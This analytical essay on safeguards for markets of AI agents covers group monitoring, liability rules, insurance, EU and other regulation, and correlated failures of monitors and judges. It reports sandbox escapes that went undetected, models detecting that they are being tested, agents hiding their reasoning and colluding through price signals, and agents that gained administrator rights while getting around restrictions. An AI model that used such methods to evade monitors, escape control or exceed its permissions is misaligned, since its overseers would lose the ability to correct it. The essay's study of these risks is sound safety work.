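A good second check reduces the work to three hours a day but misses almost one more harmful episode. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with this general structure for the company's own agents. Probes read signals inside the model, a second model reviews the activity, an investigative agent and then an automated investigation follow, and finally people respond. A market operator could run only part of such a system, because probes require access to the model's internals, and companies are unlikely to grant that access.

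*d* and *f* are hard to measure. If ten episodes in a million are harmful, an operator who reads 10,000 at random will probably find none. The operator would have to plant harmful episodes and count how many the detector caught. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and Tomašev and colleagues want regular test attacks on whole groups of agents as well as on individual ones. Planted cases resemble failures people have already thought of, so the measured detection rate will tend to be too high.

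### Monitors that share the agents' weaknesses

The last row of the table could describe a second check that runs on the same model as the first detector and repeats many of its errors. A monitor can also share weaknesses with the agents it watches, so a text that makes the agents misbehave might also affect the monitor. Anderson writes that monitors usually run on a different model from the agents but rarely on one from a different model family. METR saw a milder version of the problem when it used an OpenAI model to read the transcripts of OpenAI's agents and the model often adopted the agents' point of view.

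Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful episodes will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if their errors are identical. An operator can measure where a real pair falls between these extremes by running both on the same planted cases. The best available monitor from a different model family may be less capable than the agents, and using it may require a company to send its records to a competitor. Tomašev and colleagues think weaker AI systems might be able to oversee stronger ones, but say the safety of this needs more study as the stronger systems approach AGI.

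Even a good measure can stop being useful when agents or their owners gain from manipulating it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the market charged higher fees to dense clusters, for example, a team of analysts could send all its messages through one coordinator. Density would fall, but the team could still do everything it did before. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping the measures hidden and changing them over time, as they also propose for circuit breaker triggers.

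Training can also make bad behaviour harder to detect, without any agent planning it. Anderson argues that adding an AI grader to penalise bad behaviour won't work if the behaviour still earns high rewards, because training then favours subtler versions of it, and perhaps versions that several agents hide together. A developer can keep the monitor's verdicts out of training and use them only to start investigations. But if it retrains its models until the alerts stop, it indirectly favours behaviour that the monitor misses.

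### Monitoring at the end of 2026

AISI's December report finds that several properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening. Its technical version, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports the main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

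Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a subject out of their written reasoning when told to, but they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models leave subjects out without being told to.

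In a simulated sandbox with weak protection, a monitor checked agents' actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of episodes, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all episodes. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. In 96% of episodes in another trial, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested, which makes it harder to know how it would behave outside tests.

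Developers report similar trends. Google DeepMind rates Gemini 4 Argon as less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI found that monitorability declined markedly in GPT-6 Astra. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) predicts that written reasoning will become less useful to monitors as models grow more intelligent, although it relies on two indirect measures. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Its *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

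AISI tested individual agents, and its figures probably matter more for some kinds of group monitoring than others. An agent may leave a thought out of its reasoning, but it cannot pay another agent through the market without creating a record. The interaction graph should therefore remain more reliable than any method that depends on reading agents' thoughts. Messages fall somewhere in between. Anderson expects that training teams to use few words may make their messages harder for people and monitors to understand.

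### What the monitor learns about everyone else

Relying more on traffic records makes privacy more important. A monitor that reads every message in a market for financial reports would see unpublished results, clients' plans and the prices that competing firms pay. The graph can be built from only the time, size and endpoints of each exchange, but these can also reveal confidential information. If one company's lawyers and bankers suddenly send their agents to study a rival's accounts, anyone with access to the graph could guess that a takeover is coming and buy shares.

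The market's operator could leave the contents of messages with the agents' owners and open them only after an alert. With the detector above, this would keep 99.9% of harmless episodes private, but investigators would still open about 1,000 harmless ones every day to find nine harmful ones. Deleting old records would limit the damage from a leak, but an operator that kept only a month of traffic could not tell a cluster that formed last month from one that had been there for years.

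## Who is responsible and who runs the market

Monitoring can show which agents took part in a harmful event, but someone still has to decide who pays for the harm. Suppose a lender orders a report on a company before lending it $1 million, and five agents with four owners produce the report.

| Agent | Owner | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| A, the orchestrator | Report firm | Assigned the work and wrote that revenue had grown by 50% |
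| B | Report firm | Found the company's two latest annual filings |
| C | Data firm | Correctly copied revenue of $100 million, then $150 million |
| D | Analytics firm | Calculated growth of 50% |
| E | Checking firm | Confirmed that every figure matched the filings |

The company had changed its accounting year, so the later filing covered 15 months. Over 12 months at the same rate, revenue would have been $120 million, an increase of 20%. Agent C's output had no field for the length of the period, and no other agent requested it. The lender would have refused the loan if it had known this, and it lost the full $1 million when the company failed. Any one of the agents could have prevented the loss, so none could have caused it alone.

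### Three ways to assign the loss

Under fault-based liability, the lender must show that an owner failed to take reasonable care. A court might decide that the analytics firm should have checked the period. It might instead decide that all four firms followed normal practice, in which case the lender would bear the whole loss. Rerunning the job with one agent's work corrected would not settle who is liable, because correcting any one agent's work would have prevented the loss.

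Investigators struggle to identify which agent caused a failure, even when only one did. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which the best AI system identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5% of the time, and the exact step that caused the failure 14.2% of the time. Human experts took more than 30 hours to label the failures and marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain.

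Under strict liability, the firm that deployed the group of agents would have to pay, however careful it had been. The report firm sold the report, so it would owe the lender $1 million and could try to recover some of that from its suppliers. The lender would not have to understand how the agents worked.

This rule also gives one firm a strong reason to prevent the loss. If such an error costs a client $1 million once in 100,000 reports, the expected loss is $10 a report, so the report firm would willingly pay the data firm $4 a report to record the period. If a court instead split each loss equally among the four owners, recording the period would save the data firm only $2.50 a report, less than the $4 it costs, so the firm would have no reason to do it on its own.

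The remaining option is to treat the group as one legal entity. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, which can hold a firm liable instead of its individual employees. The lender would sue the group, which would pay from a common fund. If the fund held $300,000, the lender would still lose $700,000 unless the members had to make up the difference. A group of agents may also lack a company's assets, directors and ownership records, because it may form for one job and dissolve an hour later. A market could make groups register and deposit money before they accept work, but this would suit permanent teams better than spontaneous ones.

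Strict liability seems the best rule for the lender's case, because one firm assembled the group and collected the fee. It would also have quickly settled who had to pay after the Hugging Face intrusion, since OpenAI owned all the agents. It works less well when nobody assembled the group, as when sellers' agents match one another's prices.

Fault is easier to establish when someone combines agents on purpose. Nugteren also cites a 2024 experiment in which two models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when working together and under 3% when working separately. The study's title, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, suggests that the person who combined the models would be to blame.

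### A theorem about accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) argue in *The Accountability Horizon* that once agents are autonomous enough, there are some mixed groups of people and agents in which no scheme for assigning responsibility can meet their four conditions for being acceptable.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Only those whose actions affected the outcome can be responsible for it |
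| Foreseeability | Nobody's share of responsibility can exceed the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome |
| Non-vacuity | At least one party has more than a trivial share |
| Completeness | The shares add up to 100% |

The proof concerns a loop in which people and agents react to one another, such as a trader who keeps adjusting the instructions of two trading agents. Let *a* be the autonomy of the least autonomous agent in the loop. It is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1: how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how much of what it believes the supervisor cannot infer. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can predict its outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. Under the foreseeability condition, no member's share can exceed 1 − *a* either. Attributability excludes everyone outside the loop, so the shares of its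 *n* members add up to at most

*n*(1 − *a*).

Completeness requires the members' shares of responsibility to total 1, which is impossible if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. If *a* is 0.7 in the trader's loop, each of the three members can bear at most 30%, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. This contradiction arises even without the non-vacuity condition.

The theorem does not apply to the lender's case because no person is in the loop of agents. It could apply if an analyst read each draft and sent back corrections. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest that designers stop agents from adapting to a reviewer's responses within the same decision, but the analyst then couldn't get a draft corrected. Their numerical examples use invented scores, and their simulation of 3,000 groups tests whether the formulas are consistent, not whether real agents cross the threshold.

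The argument also does not justify its step from unpredictable agents to the limit of 1 − *a*. Someone who knows nothing about a coin can still predict heads with probability one half. Similarly, a trader who cannot tell what an agent believes can still estimate how often such loops go wrong.

The foreseeability condition is harder to accept, because it compares a probability with a share of responsibility. If a man knowingly takes a 1% risk of burning down his neighbour's house, and it burns down, the condition limits his responsibility to 1% even though he acted alone. The four conditions therefore conflict even when no AI is involved. The proof also assumes that nobody outside the loop influences it. In a market, the trader's agents would probably buy data from other agents, whose owners could bear part of the responsibility.

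Foreseeability is the most reasonable condition to drop for compensation, and strict liability already doesn't require it. A weaker version is worth keeping for punishment, since few people would want to imprison a manager for a loss nobody could have foreseen. Courts can also stop insisting on individual shares. Under joint and several liability, an injured party can collect the full amount from any defendant, and the defendants then divide the cost among themselves. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine as a precedent. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole affected the outcome.

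### Insurance and the problem of shared failures

A liability rule does little for the lender if the report firm cannot pay $1 million. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore require agents to carry insurance, with premiums that depend on their role and assessed risk. Insurers could refuse to cover agents without adequate controls, which would keep those agents out of the market.

Insurance works well when failures are independent. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. The insurer expects ten claims, and the chance of more than 20 is less than 1 in 500. Now suppose all the firms use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw in it causes all 1,000 claims at once. In the table, the insurer holds enough money to pay the claims in a bad year, and holding it costs 5% of that amount annually.

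| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims a year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in a bad year | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Reserve needed beyond average claims | $10 million | $990 million |
| Yearly cost of the reserve | $0.5 million | $49.5 million |
| Premium per firm | $10,500 | $59,500 |

The average loss is the same, but the premium is almost six times as high. The insurer also has no good way to learn the true risk. Ten years without a shared failure would be 90% likely if its yearly chance were 1% and 99% likely if it were 0.1%, although average claims would be ten times as high in the first case.

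Insurers could exclude shared failures from their policies, but victims would then go unpaid in the worst cases. A government could cover losses above a limit, which would move the risk to taxpayers and give owners less reason to avoid it. A better first step might be for insurers to charge more to cover agents that run on very common models. Owners would then have a reason to use different models, and insurers would face fewer claims at once.

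### Standards and private auditors

Standards can help insurers price risks by giving them comparable information about agents. Tomašev and colleagues want owners to disclose incidents, test results and the resources their agents use, with lighter requirements for small firms. Standards can also prevent some failures directly. In the lender's case, a rule that every financial figure must include its period and currency would probably have prevented the failure.

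Official standards take time, however. A high-risk AI system that follows the relevant official standards is presumed to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated.

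Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking compliance through a "regulatory market", in which a government sets safety goals and licenses private auditors and insurers that compete to enforce them. Competition might produce better tests than a government could design alone. But if owners choose their own auditors, they may prefer lenient ones. A regulator could assign auditors at random, recheck some of their work and withdraw the licences of those that miss too much. An auditor hired to examine only Agent C would still have missed the problem in the lender's report, so some auditors would need authority to test agents from several owners together.

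### Who controls the market's operator

The operator of a controlled market needs the power to expel agents, seize deposits and halt trade. Tomašev and colleagues warn that anyone who captures this power could switch off the safeguards or use them as weapons. A company that ran the market and also sold reports there could read its rivals' messages and freeze their agents at a busy time. A state could use the directory of owners to find the agents that work for its critics.

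Agents could also take control of the market, even if they didn't set out to run it. Some of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face case gained administrator rights over their shared software service while trying to get around restrictions. In a market, AI systems would judge contracts, review alerts and probably write some of the operator's software, which would give agents more ways to gain control.

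Dividing control among several bodies would make capture harder but decisions slower, and a circuit breaker may have to act within seconds. One compromise would let any one of them halt the market for an hour but require several to agree to extend the halt or take an owner's deposit.

Tomašev and colleagues also want to prevent any agent, owner or group from accumulating too much computing power. One that did could outcompete the others and then resist correction. Ruan proposes taxes that rise as a participant grows. An owner could avoid such a tax by splitting into several companies, so the operator would again have to trace common ownership. It would also need to recognise separate owners whose agents act as one. Neither a tax nor a cap would cover computing power that an owner rents outside the market.

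### Separating the powers of agents

Ruan objects to letting the same agent plan a task, carry it out and judge the result, and calls this a "logic monopoly". Ruan proposes dividing each job among three branches. Legislation sets the terms and limits in contracts that software enforces. Execution does the work inside protected hardware. Adjudication checks the result before anyone receives it or any irreversible action takes place, and sends disputes to a judicial body. To make capture harder, Ruan would also place overseers in different institutions from the agents they oversee.

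In the lender's case, the legislative branch could have required that growth rates compare periods of equal length, but only if someone had thought of this beforehand. The report already had an independent checker, Agent E, which missed the problem because it checked only whether the figures matched. Separation protects against agents that approve their own bad work, but does less to catch mistakes that nobody thinks to look for. All three branches would also depend on NetX's blockchain, so whoever controlled it might influence them all. Ruan acknowledges that it is not yet clear when everyone would have reason to accept the judicial body's decisions.

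Evans and colleagues propose a similar division between human institutions. A labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software, for example, and a court's AI could examine risk assessments made by a government agency's AI. They argue that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself, and doubt that a financial regulator using spreadsheets could detect collusion between AI trading platforms. These checks would be weaker if all the institutions bought their AI from the same few companies.

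### Losing control without breaking a rule

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) raises a deeper objection that applies even if nobody captures the market and every agent obeys its rules. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and staff. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

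Competition could drive the process. Suppose a person at each report firm decides which companies to investigate and approves the conclusions. One firm lets its agents make these decisions, cuts its prices and wins clients, so the others do the same. Eventually agents commission reports from other agents and invest based on them. People may still own the firms, but few understand the decisions or could go back to making them without losing business. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses of influence reinforce one another, because those who gain economic power can use it to change laws and public opinion.

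Defenders of agent markets can reply that the markets' designers write the rules. Tomašev and colleagues want markets to reward agents for following agreed norms and for good long-term results as well as for profit. Designers could also let only humans vote on changes to the rules, give each person's agent an equal budget, or return part of the agents' earnings to the public. Such rules would be much harder to introduce into an economy that had developed without design.

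The reply is convincing about what a market could do at first, but less convincing about what would happen later. People would need political power to keep these rules, and the objection is that they would be losing that power. Owners could also move to a market without the rules. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues applies equally to a single very capable model, which could also displace workers. It does not establish how quickly people would lose influence, or whether voters would act before they lost too much.

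### What the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act assigns duties to companies that develop or use AI, depending on the risks of a system's intended use and a model's capabilities. Most of its rules have applied since 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them, but calls this view preliminary. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly concludes that the law addresses the main risks in principle, but that its application to agents needs closer study.

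Draft guidelines from May 2026 come closest to a rule for groups of agents. They treat linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system, according to Nugteren, who works at Microsoft AI and wrote as a fellow of the research institute Mila. A company therefore could not avoid the rules by dividing a hiring decision among five agents. But the guidelines do not cover risks that arise when separately controlled agents interact and no combination of them has a high-risk purpose. The lender's report would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the main areas they cover, such as employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, and analysing a company is not among them.

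Under the Act, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose may take on the duties of the system's provider, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission is preparing separate guidance on responsibility along the supply chain. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, want oversight to shift towards orchestration, where someone decides how agents work together. This would suit the lender's case, but not a group of agents without an orchestrator.

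A code of practice gives developers of the most capable models a way to comply with the Act. Under the code, they must evaluate tendencies that include collusion and miscoordination, but these tests cover one model at a time. The code's rules on responsibility also deal with matters inside each provider. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how a provider should divide four risk-management roles among its own people.

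The Act also divides the evidence after an accident. Developers of the most capable models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. Each company describes what is in its own logs, so every authority might miss how the agents interacted. Providers of high-risk systems will have to analyse how their systems interact with other systems, but the Act gives them no way to share what they find. Nugteren recommends joint investigations across companies and a way for researchers and users to report suspected incidents.

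### Singapore, the United States and financial markets

Singapore's framework for agentic AI addresses groups of agents more directly. It warns that one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others, and an update on 20 May 2026 added examples of how organisations manage multi-agent systems and agents from outside suppliers, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. In the lender's case, this would identify four accountable firms but not how much each should pay.

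In the United States, NIST's standards work on agents has focused on identity and permissions. Such standards would help a court establish which agents took part in a job and who authorised them, but the court would still have to decide who was responsible for the result.

Financial regulators have the most experience with programs that interact. The EU's MiFID II rules, which took effect in 2018, require trading venues to make members test their algorithms and to provide test environments. The US market access rule of 2010 requires brokers to apply risk limits before orders reach an exchange. Together with circuit breakers, these rules govern the market as well as each participant. But they apply to trading and would not generally cover agents that sell one another analysis or software.

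| Framework | Status | How it treats interacting agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk rules postponed | Mostly through duties on each company; draft guidance treats some linked agents as one system |
| EU code of practice | A way for model developers to comply with the Act | Tests each model for tendencies such as collusion |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Covers multi-agent systems and outside suppliers' agents |
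| NIST's work on agent identity | Guidance and a demonstration project | Helps identify agents and what they may do |
| Financial trading rules | Binding | Require tests, limits and halts for the market, but only for trading |

### Agents that cross borders

An owner barred from a market in one country could register its agents in another with weaker rules. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want all agent markets to meet a basic set of safety standards, with some way to verify that countries enforce them. Countries could keep agent markets within their borders or let them operate internationally. Separate national markets would make it clearer which country's courts had authority, but would cut agents off from useful specialists abroad. In an international market, a lender might have to sue four firms in four countries.

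Joint testing may be easier to agree on than joint liability. In a 2025 essay, researchers at SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, wrote that no framework required or enabled AI companies to test how their agents interact with those of other companies. They proposed neutral test environments for models from different providers, and suggested that the International Telecommunication Union, the network of national AI safety institutes and the industry's Frontier Model Forum could coordinate the work. Companies might hesitate to expose their agents to competitors, but they could agree to share only the failures the tests revealed.

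## Whether the safeguards add up

Every safeguard described so far fails some of the time. Defence in depth works only if those failures are largely uncorrelated, as Tomašev and colleagues accept. A short calculation shows how much depends on that condition.

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful actions. If they fail independently, one harmful action in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all three. But if half of each layer's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three, that cause alone lets through 5%, which is fifty times as much. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If each of *n* layers misses a share *p* of harmful actions, and a share *b* of those misses has the common cause, the proportion that gets through is roughly

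*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)ⁿ.

The table shows the result when *p* is 10%.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Harm that passes three layers | Harm that passes ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 5% | 0.59% | 0.50% |
| 50% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Even if only one failure in twenty has a common cause, adding seven layers to the original three lowers the total failure rate only from 0.59% to 0.50%. Removing the common cause from the original three layers would lower it far more.

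### Where a common cause could come from

One possible cause is a shared AI model. In a market for financial reports, Agent C, the judge that approves its payment and the monitor that reviews its records might all run on the same model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this problem in software, where a flaw can survive because the same model writes, defends and tests the program. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) derives a limit on what monitors with a shared model can detect, and adding more monitors does not raise it.

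Reputation scores, fines, monitoring and court cases would all rely on a shared log, so one false entry could cause errors in all of them. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that even a diverse group of agents fails together when every member reads the same faulty evidence. Anderson adds that something in a shared environment, such as a laboratory's common store of code, could make every agent that encounters it misbehave.

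An operator's mistake can undermine several safeguards at once. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the false belief that the test environments were offline weakened the isolation, Claude Mythos 5's own restraint and a monitor that read the model's reasoning.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Using different models would remove some common causes of failure if the models made different mistakes, but often they don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so part of the agreement may come from the questions. But agreement was also higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, whoever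 made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. In that study, AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

This greatly reduces the value of a panel of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is *φ*, then *k* judges are worth

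*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. With the measured *φ* of 0.39, nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

Correlations between pairs can also understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% implied by the correlations between pairs. The figure is based on only 17 problems, so the true excess could be smaller or larger.

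Anderson's advice to choose monitors from a different model family than the agents may help less than hoped. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used signals inside 15 open models to infer whether each model accepted a statement as true. Errors were less correlated between families (0.26) than within them (0.36). Yet two models from different families accepted the same false statement 8.9% of the time, almost as often as two from the same family (9.8%). With another way of reading the signals, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

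The reason is that shared mistakes depend on accuracy as well as correlation. If two monitors accept false statements at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both accept the same false statement at the rate

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two monitors from one family each erred 25% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.36, both would be wrong about the same 13.0% of false statements. Replacing one with a monitor from another family would lower the correlation to 0.26, but if the new monitor erred 32% of the time, both would be wrong about 13.3%.

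Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An operator could ask two monitors whether a company's revenue rose, and separately whether it failed to rise. If both monitors answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The method misses shared errors when each monitor's answers are wrong but consistent with each other.

### Why a different kind of check helps more

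A check that uses no language model can fail much more independently. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards on 560 actions that they should have blocked. One safeguard was a list of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the others were AI judges. The table counts an action as caught if a safeguard referred it to a person.

| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
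|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges' results are very close to the example at the start of this section, in which half of all failures have a common cause. Accuracy alone was a poor guide to how well safeguards worked together. The rules were less accurate than a second judge, but pairing a judge with them instead left only a quarter as many joint misses. Extra rules for cloud services cut the list's own misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. Yang also found that the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in areas they were not written for, so their independence is of limited use there.

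Layers of safeguards can be worth having even if they sometimes fail together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment by having AI agents write 48 programs from the same specification. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so a market's rulebook could also make agents fail together, even if every agent ran on a different model.

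### Whether alignment methods fail together

Aligning a single model also relies on layers of safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. The three methods that are cheapest to use today are training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, and they share almost all of their weaknesses. All three could fail if a model learned early to fake good behaviour, or if its answers were as hard to judge as to produce. Training on human feedback could also fail if a model became so much more capable than people that they could no longer judge its answers. Collusion and sudden jumps in ability mainly threaten the other two, which use one AI to train another.

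Other methods complement one another better. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. This might expose a deceptive model, but it fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering changes how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. It needs no second model, so it is not vulnerable to collusion, but a deceptive model might fool it. Dung and Mai judge that together the two methods would cover every condition except one, in which a model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations.

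Dung and Mai base their comparison on argument rather than measurement, and they do not estimate how likely each condition is. Two methods with the same weakness might still fail on different occasions. The comparison also leaves out monitoring and governance, which Dung and Mai consider promising because these work so differently. Their analysis therefore gives some support to adding market rules to alignment, but not to adding more AI judges.

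### Safeguards that work against each other

Safeguards can also weaken one another. Tomašev and colleagues want a permanent record of agents' decisions, but they want the conditions that trigger an intervention to stay secret. If the record shows that the market halted an agent that sent 94 messages in a minute but not one that sent 88, anyone who can read both entries knows roughly where the limit is. The operator could show the record only to investigators, but an owner who appeals against a halt needs to see the evidence.

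Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence, because an agent can't deliberately avoid an offence it doesn't know about. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the enforced rules that reduced collusion were public. A market could likewise publish its list of offences and penalties, and keep secret only which transactions it will audit.

Reputation protects clients from bad agents but also shuts out good new ones, because an agent without ratings can't get the work it needs to earn them. If clients send 80% of their reports to the best-rated agent, a flaw in its model will affect 80% of reports. Reputation then creates a new common cause of errors and undermines the limits on concentrated power that Tomašev and colleagues also propose. Reserving some low-risk jobs for newcomers would help but lead to a few more errors.

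Taxes and safety checks can drive agents out of the market. Suppose 4% of jobs outside the market cause harm. Under light rules, 1% of jobs inside cause harm and 90% of all jobs take place there, so the overall rate is 1.3%. Stricter rules halve the rate inside to 0.5% but raise costs so much that only half of all jobs stay, and the overall rate rises to 2.25%. The operator's records would still show a clear improvement, because they cover only jobs inside the market. The SWARM simulations could not reveal this problem because their agents could not leave.

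### Three cases with well-aligned models

Better models might make some of these costly safeguards unnecessary. The table shows, for three cases, how much each safeguard would still contribute if every model did what its owner asked within the law, never knowingly cheated and reported problems honestly.

| Safeguard | Price-fixing | Spreading misconduct | Copies inside one company |
|---|---|---|---|
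| Isolation | Little, because sellers can match public prices | Some, by slowing honest errors | Much, if it covers every shared service |
| Admission and identity | Little, because every seller would pass | Some, by tracing where an error began | Some, by showing which copy acted |
| Prices and penalties | Much, by making high prices unprofitable | Little, because nobody is cheating for gain | Almost nothing, because the company would pay itself |
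| Circuit breakers | Little, because the harm builds slowly | Much, if a shared record is wrong | Much, by limiting how many copies repeat a mistake |
| Group monitoring | Much, by comparing prices with costs | Some, by finding a common source | Much, by combining records from separate runs |
| Legal responsibility | Much, by giving owners a reason to change their pricing | Some, by deciding who pays | Some, but mainly for harm to outsiders |

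Group safeguards add the most protection against price-fixing. A well-aligned selling agent would refuse to join a cartel, but it could still match a public price because that serves its owner. A developer could train the agent to care about customers' costs as well, but owners might then switch to one that puts their profits first. Enforced rules apply to every seller, so no owner loses business by accepting them.

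Alignment is the main safeguard against misconduct, because if no agent cheats, there is no cheating for others to copy. Honest errors can still spread. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents accept faulty output from one another, especially if they communicate in ordinary language and run on the same model. It concludes that making individual agents more reliable also reduces spreading failures, so for these errors, improving single models largely protects the group too.

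Copies of an AI agent inside one company can fail together without any bad intent. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. Although the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered their scores. Even with better values, copies might still make the same choice when a task required them to make different ones. A team of agents can also lose track of a client's restriction when it divides up the work.

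### What a laboratory could borrow from a market

Most market rules have no purpose inside a single company. A directory would list the same owner for every agent, a forfeited bond would return to the company that paid it, and there would be no competing owners. The nearest thing to a price is the reward a model receives in training. A laboratory can change that reward for its own models, while a market operator could not change it for other companies' models. But OpenAI suspects that its own training taught agents to seek out the collaborators who helped them attack Hugging Face.

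The technical safeguards are easier to transfer. A laboratory could give each agent its own short-lived credentials, treat every test run as a separate sub-market, and record what agents write to any service they share. Software could then compare records across runs and pause the agents involved when agents in one run start reading messages from another. These measures would have addressed the way OpenAI's agents communicated.

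One operator would still run all of these safeguards. In June, OpenAI's staff saw agents using the message board and advised that the run could continue, so better software might only have given them another alert to misjudge. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies of trained overseers with the power to investigate a market and intervene. That may be the most valuable idea for a laboratory to adopt, because an overseer who does not answer to the team running a test has less reason to let it continue.

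### Whether a group is easier to govern than a single mind

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that regulating visible dealings between agents may be easier than aligning the hidden reasoning of one system. For example, an operator can refuse a payment without knowing why an agent wants to make it, change a rule for every agent in a day, or try the rule in one sub-market first. The program that reduced collusion did not retrain the models or rewrite their decisions. A market may also give people more chances to learn. Krier, who also co-wrote the DeepMind paper, notes in *Of Swarms and Sand Gods* that much early safety thinking assumed a single, decisively powerful agent, which left only one chance to get alignment right and no warning if it was going wrong. In a group, a few agents might fail early and visibly enough for people to correct the rest.

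Overseers may see a transaction without understanding what it signals. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that prices, quantities and timing can all carry signals, so two sellers could use a price ending in seven to mean that it is the other's turn to win. Each agent is also as opaque as any other model, and the market relies on more such models as judges and monitors. If a widely used model were misaligned, it could cause most layers of safeguards to fail at once.

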